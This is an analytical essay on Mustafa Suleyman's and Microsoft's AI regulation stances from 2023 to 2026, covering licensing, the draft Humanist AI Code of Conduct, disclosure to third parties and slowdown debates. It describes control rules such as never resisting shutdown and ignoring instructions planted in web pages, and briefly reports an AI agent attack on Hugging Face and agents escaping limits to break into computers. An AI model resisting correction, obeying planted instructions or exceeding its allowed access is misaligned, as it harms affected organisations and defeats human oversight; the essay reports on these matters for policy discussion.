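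Focusing regulation on the largest companies would spare small ones some of the burden, and it fits Suleyman's call for audits of the biggest training runs. It does less to address the concerns of Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Kak told TIME that industry had captured the whole discussion, and feared that if companies set the terms, new rules would entrench their interests. That could happen even if the rules applied only to the largest companies.

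In March, an open letter had called for companies to stop training large AI systems for six months. At a press conference during the summit, Suleyman said he disagreed with those who wanted a pause on the next generation of models. But he said "I don't rule it out" and that "at some point over the next five years or so" people would have to consider the question very seriously. He saw no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed significant catastrophic harms, but he thought the question would become sensible as companies built models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger over the following three or four years.

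He was predicting that the question would come up, and he did not say what evidence would justify a pause or who would order one. His remark was in line with other discussion at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the discussions, records a session on losing control of AI in which participants concluded that greater restrictions, or even a pause in some aspects of frontier development, might be suitable in the near term. Participants in another session discussed licensing.

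Three years later, on 30 November 2026, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports. Under that rule, whether to build a model would depend on whether it can be controlled rather than on its size.

### British policy since the summit

Britain still had no general AI law in late 2026. It relied on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition and product safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A government spokesperson said in September that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

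The UK approach resembles the reliance on existing regulators that Suleyman endorsed at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, but he was discussing American policy. He doesn't appear to have said whether he thinks the UK approach is good enough.

Suleyman came closest to addressing the subject on 29 December 2025, as guest editor of the BBC radio programme *Today*. The Independent's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman warns against ‘uncontrollable’ AI* reports that he called for stronger guardrails and told listeners that if they weren't a little afraid, they weren't paying attention. Shehadi, in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, adds that Suleyman wanted developers to prove they could contain and secure future systems. This resembles the "provable safety" he suggested in 2023. He does not seem to have said on the programme which British law or regulator should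 enforce such a requirement.

British politicians later made more specific proposals. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security risks. On 30 November, the day of Suleyman's Axios interview, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham's principle is very close to Suleyman's own language, but Suleyman is not known to have commented publicly on either initiative. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for UK-led rules in October, but that is a company position and doesn't show what Suleyman thinks of them.

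## What he has called for at Microsoft, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft already wanted licences for powerful AI when Suleyman joined in March 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, published a policy blueprint, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), in May 2023 and argued for licences at a British technology conference that year. He said that a powerful model would probably have to pass a safety review before release, as an aeroplane or a bus does, and that "in our view it probably should get a licence" (quoted in City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*). Smith's position was clearer than Suleyman's 2023 proposal, which left open whether a company would need the licence to train a model or to release it. Lucy Powell, then Labour's digital spokesperson, also supported licences at the conference, though she too worried about monopolies.

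Smith speaks for Microsoft on policy. Suleyman runs its AI laboratory, and his requests to governments since 2024 have mostly been less specific than Smith's.

### The humanist superintelligence essay

On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced that he would lead a new Superintelligence Team at Microsoft. His accompanying essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He wanted to build a "humanist" kind that would work on particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay subordinate to people. His main example was medicine. A Microsoft system had solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while he said the best human doctors solved about 20%. He thought that systems confined to one field would be easier to contain and to align (to make them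 "care" enough about people not to harm them).

This is a reasonable idea for a diagnostic tool. It is harder to apply to another of his examples, an AI companion for everyone, which would teach, get things done and offer emotional support, and so has no obvious field to be confined to.

Suleyman asks very little of governments in the essay. He writes that the time has come to consider "what societal boundaries, norms and laws we want around this process", and that oversight is welcome when the stakes are so high, but he doesn't propose a licence, an audit or an agency. He describes a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster than careful ones, and says that solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. The same problem had led him to call for binding rules in *The Coming Wave*, but in the essay he says the solution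 starts with a willingness to be open and to talk to regulators, the public and others in the field.

Suleyman said that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could give him a reassuring answer on how to guarantee that superintelligence would be safe. He also asked, but did not answer, who should judge whether people might lose control of it.

He was more specific on the BBC's *Today* programme that December. He named three capabilities that some developers were designing into AI, according to Shehadi: improving itself, setting its own goals and operating with complete autonomy. He thought people couldn't control a system with all three. "It's going to overwhelm us," he said. A law could in principle require permission to combine those capabilities, much as he had suggested in 2023 that self-improvement be licensed.

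### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for its own models, and announced a public consultation on it in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft runs to 37 pages and took five or six months to prepare, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman described the draft as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

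*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), an analysis for businesses that might use Microsoft's models, describes the rules as a chain of command. The Code comes first, followed by the policies of "operators", the organisations that build products on the models, and then the preferences of the people who use those products.

If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on one of the models and tells it to discuss only banking, the assistant should politely refuse a customer who asks for help with a novel, because the bank's policy outranks the customer's wishes. But if the bank told the model to hide its actions from auditors, the model should refuse, because the Code outranks the bank. And if the assistant opened a web page that contained an instruction to transfer money, it should not act on that instruction, because under the Code web pages, files and other AI systems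 have no authority by default.

The strictest rules are about control. A model must never resist a person who interrupts, corrects or shuts it down, and it must not disguise the record of its actions. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new authorisation. If it can only finish a task by meaningfully breaking the Code, it should fail the task. This last rule addresses a well-known worry that AI agents will do something dangerous because it helps them reach a goal.

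The Code applies only to MAI models, which Microsoft AI develops itself, and not to other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. When the draft came out, Microsoft was not yet using it to train models. The company planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide the models it would develop in 2027 and later.

Hennis does not describe any outside body with the power to enforce the Code. Under the Code, models must not deceive auditors, but this does not give auditors a right to inspect Microsoft. The Code also does not change legal duties or contracts, and Microsoft calls it a "north star" that does not guarantee how its models behave today. Hennis advises customers to treat it as evidence of what the company intends. Customers could still catch a model breaking some of the rules, such as the agreed stopping point, because these are specific enough to test.

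When Suleyman launched seven MAI models in June 2026, he wrote that developers would be able to adjust the models' weights for the first time. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a model that follows the Code when Microsoft releases it might not after a customer retrains it.

### Third-party disclosure

The Code came out during an argument about whether the industry should slow down. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Dario Amodei wrote that the leading laboratories had to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would take similar steps, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei.

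On the day the Code appeared, Suleyman told *Fortune* that companies needed to coordinate, and that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft was involved in a safety pact that Altman had hinted at.

Suleyman's proposal can be read as asking for less than Amodei had just promised. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Under disclosure alone, a company whose new model could break into a bank's network would have to tell a trusted outsider. The outsider would learn only what the company chose to test and report, and would need something like Amodei's arrangement to check it.

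Laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years, Suleyman said, but he named four obstacles:

- finding a neutral third party
- defining what embedded evaluation would involve in practice
- setting a date for it to begin
- settling the details with regulators

The first looks the easiest to overcome. He had suggested in 2023 using penetration testers with security clearance, and several governments had since set up testing institutes. The fourth is harder because it depends on a government that wants to take part.

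In the same interview he dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame." As with his "bonkers distraction" remark in 2023, he was probably objecting more to how people talk about the risk than to the idea that it exists.

Three days later Suleyman appeared on *Decoder*, The Verge's technology podcast. The host, Nilay Patel, wanted to know which dangers were real and whether the industry needed to slow down. The episode's title begins *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real* and also includes the claim that Anthropic "is making it worse". The episode notes link to an essay in which Suleyman warned about "model welfare", the idea that people may owe some moral consideration to AI systems. Anthropic takes that idea seriously, which may be part of what he was objecting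 to.

### Would coordination create a cartel?

The same notes link to an article in The Verge, which asks in the headline whether the slowdown is "a safety pact or a cartel". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because customers then get less choice and pay more. An agreement to delay stronger models could look much the same, even if everyone who signed it was worried about safety.

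Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, made a harsher version of the charge. It argued that the American executives' real motive was "maintaining market dominance", and pointed out that their companies were still buying more computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper has an obvious interest, since Chinese laboratories are the main challengers, but its point that a company can call for a slowdown without slowing down is fair. The article was about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, not Suleyman.

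The companies responded by asking for government approval. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from Washington so that competitors could coordinate on safety, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). A waiver would make cooperation legal, but whether companies could also use it to protect their position would depend on what the government let them agree on and whether anyone outside the industry could see the terms.

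This objection applies less to Suleyman's proposal than to a joint slowdown. If each company reports to an outsider but still decides for itself when to release a model, the companies have not agreed to restrict supply. The objection would apply again if they used the outsider's findings to agree on a common pace, which is roughly what advocates of a slowdown want.

### China, Trump and whether regulation slows companies down

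President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown almost at once. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. Stanciuc points out that the calls for a slowdown came from three of the companies Trump was counting on to win. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories had also signed a letter asking the government to develop ways to pace the technology.

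On 19 September Trump went further, writing on social media that his government would never hinder the industry. He had also called fears of uncontrolled AI a hoax. Suleyman disagreed with him that weekend on CNN, on a programme that IT之家's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：美国不应该以中国AI发展太快为理由反对监管* (2026) identifies as *Fareed Zakaria GPS*. Suleyman said Americans should not use China as an excuse for neglecting their own work on AI safety, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. He thought every developer should set clear safety limits for its models, as Microsoft had begun to do. He also thought regulation meant building shared norms and standards that made AI safer, and that it would not necessarily slow companies down.

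This was a direct reply to the main American argument against regulation, and he made it while running a division of a company with a lot of government business. It also avoids the hardest part of that argument, which concerns measures that slow developers down. He is probably right about rules that take little time to follow, such as a duty to report accidents. But Amodei was asking companies to slow down on purpose, and a licence that kept a finished model off the market for three months would slow its developer too. Someone who thinks the race with China is decisive will object to exactly those measures. In the book, Suleyman had treated rivalry between states as one of the main reasons regulation would fall short. On CNN he was talking about what the United States should do, not what it is likely to do.

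He had criticized Anthropic earlier in the week, but he praised another rival, OpenAI, for disclosing a safety incident, according to Gao. That praise fits his call for third-party disclosure.

It is unclear where Suleyman stands on US state AI laws or on federal pre-emption, in which a national law would override them. His 2025 essay mentions neither. His call for shared standards could support a single national law, which would give companies one set of rules to follow, but is also compatible with states acting while Congress does not.

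### Microsoft's proposals in October 2026

Smith was more specific than Suleyman about what the law should require. In a BBC podcast released on 11 October, he complained that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI". *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three measures Smith wanted.

He proposed an emergency brake for any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or devices that act on their own. Both the company running the model and the cloud service hosting it would need a way to stop it. For example, if an AI system managing a power grid went wrong, the cloud provider could stop it even if the model's operator had not noticed or could not respond.

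He also wanted a legal duty to report incidents. If an AI agent escaped its limits and broke into another organisation's computers, that organisation would have a right to know, as people often do when a company loses their data. His proposal followed a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Smith's third measure, which he called the most important, would have government evaluators decide whether to approve a frontier model before its release. This is in effect licensing, and close to what he had supported in 2023. He thought Britain should lead because its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models, and because people in Washington see London differently from Brussels. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

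These are Microsoft's positions, but they complement Suleyman's. The institute Smith recommended could be the neutral third party that Suleyman said was hard to find, and disclosure would give its evaluators information to work from. But in September Suleyman called only for telling outsiders what a model could do, while Smith wanted a government to be able to block its release.

### "If we can't align it, we should not build it"

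In November Suleyman returned to recursive self-improvement, the subject he had worried about most consistently since 2023. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability and said it made him "really, really nervous". The article also criticizes Microsoft for racing to the frontier and putting AI agents on people's Windows computers while the head of its AI division described the danger.

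Amodei made a similar point on 25 November, writing that there might need to be limits on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems. He was responding to a report that many people at Anthropic favoured handing some human decisions to superintelligent AI, a view he said he did not hold. He accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans such as "human control". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans. This was perhaps a little awkward, since Microsoft had presented its own Code as a way to keep AI under human control.

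A few days later he told Axios that people should not build what they can't align, his most categorical statement so far. International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) quotes him adding that "we should stop entirely", because the technology's purpose is to improve human wellbeing. Amodei, by contrast, considered stopping or pausing AI "infeasible" and wanted companies to slow down enough to get through the dangerous period safely.

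Suleyman's rule may require less of companies in practice than Amodei's, although it sounds stricter. Amodei wanted them to change their pace immediately. Suleyman's rule takes effect only when someone concludes that a system can't be aligned, and a developer can nearly always say that it hasn't aligned the system yet. If the rule instead means that nobody should build a system until they know how to align it, it would already rule out general superintelligence, because by his own account in 2025, nobody had a reassuring answer on how to make that safe.

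Suleyman has a reply to the charge that Microsoft keeps building anyway. He wrote in his essay that the company was "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits", and that systems for particular fields would carry less risk. On that view, Microsoft can keep developing a medical model while refusing to build an unlimited one. But its plans make the two hard to tell apart. The models it launched in June included a general reasoning model, and Suleyman promised customers that Microsoft would "push the frontier". He expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold within three years.

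A lot therefore depends on who decides whether a model is aligned. Under Smith's proposal, government evaluators would have a say before release. Suleyman didn't say in his statement to Axios who should decide, and the Code, which is the nearest thing Microsoft has to a written standard, leaves the decision to the company.
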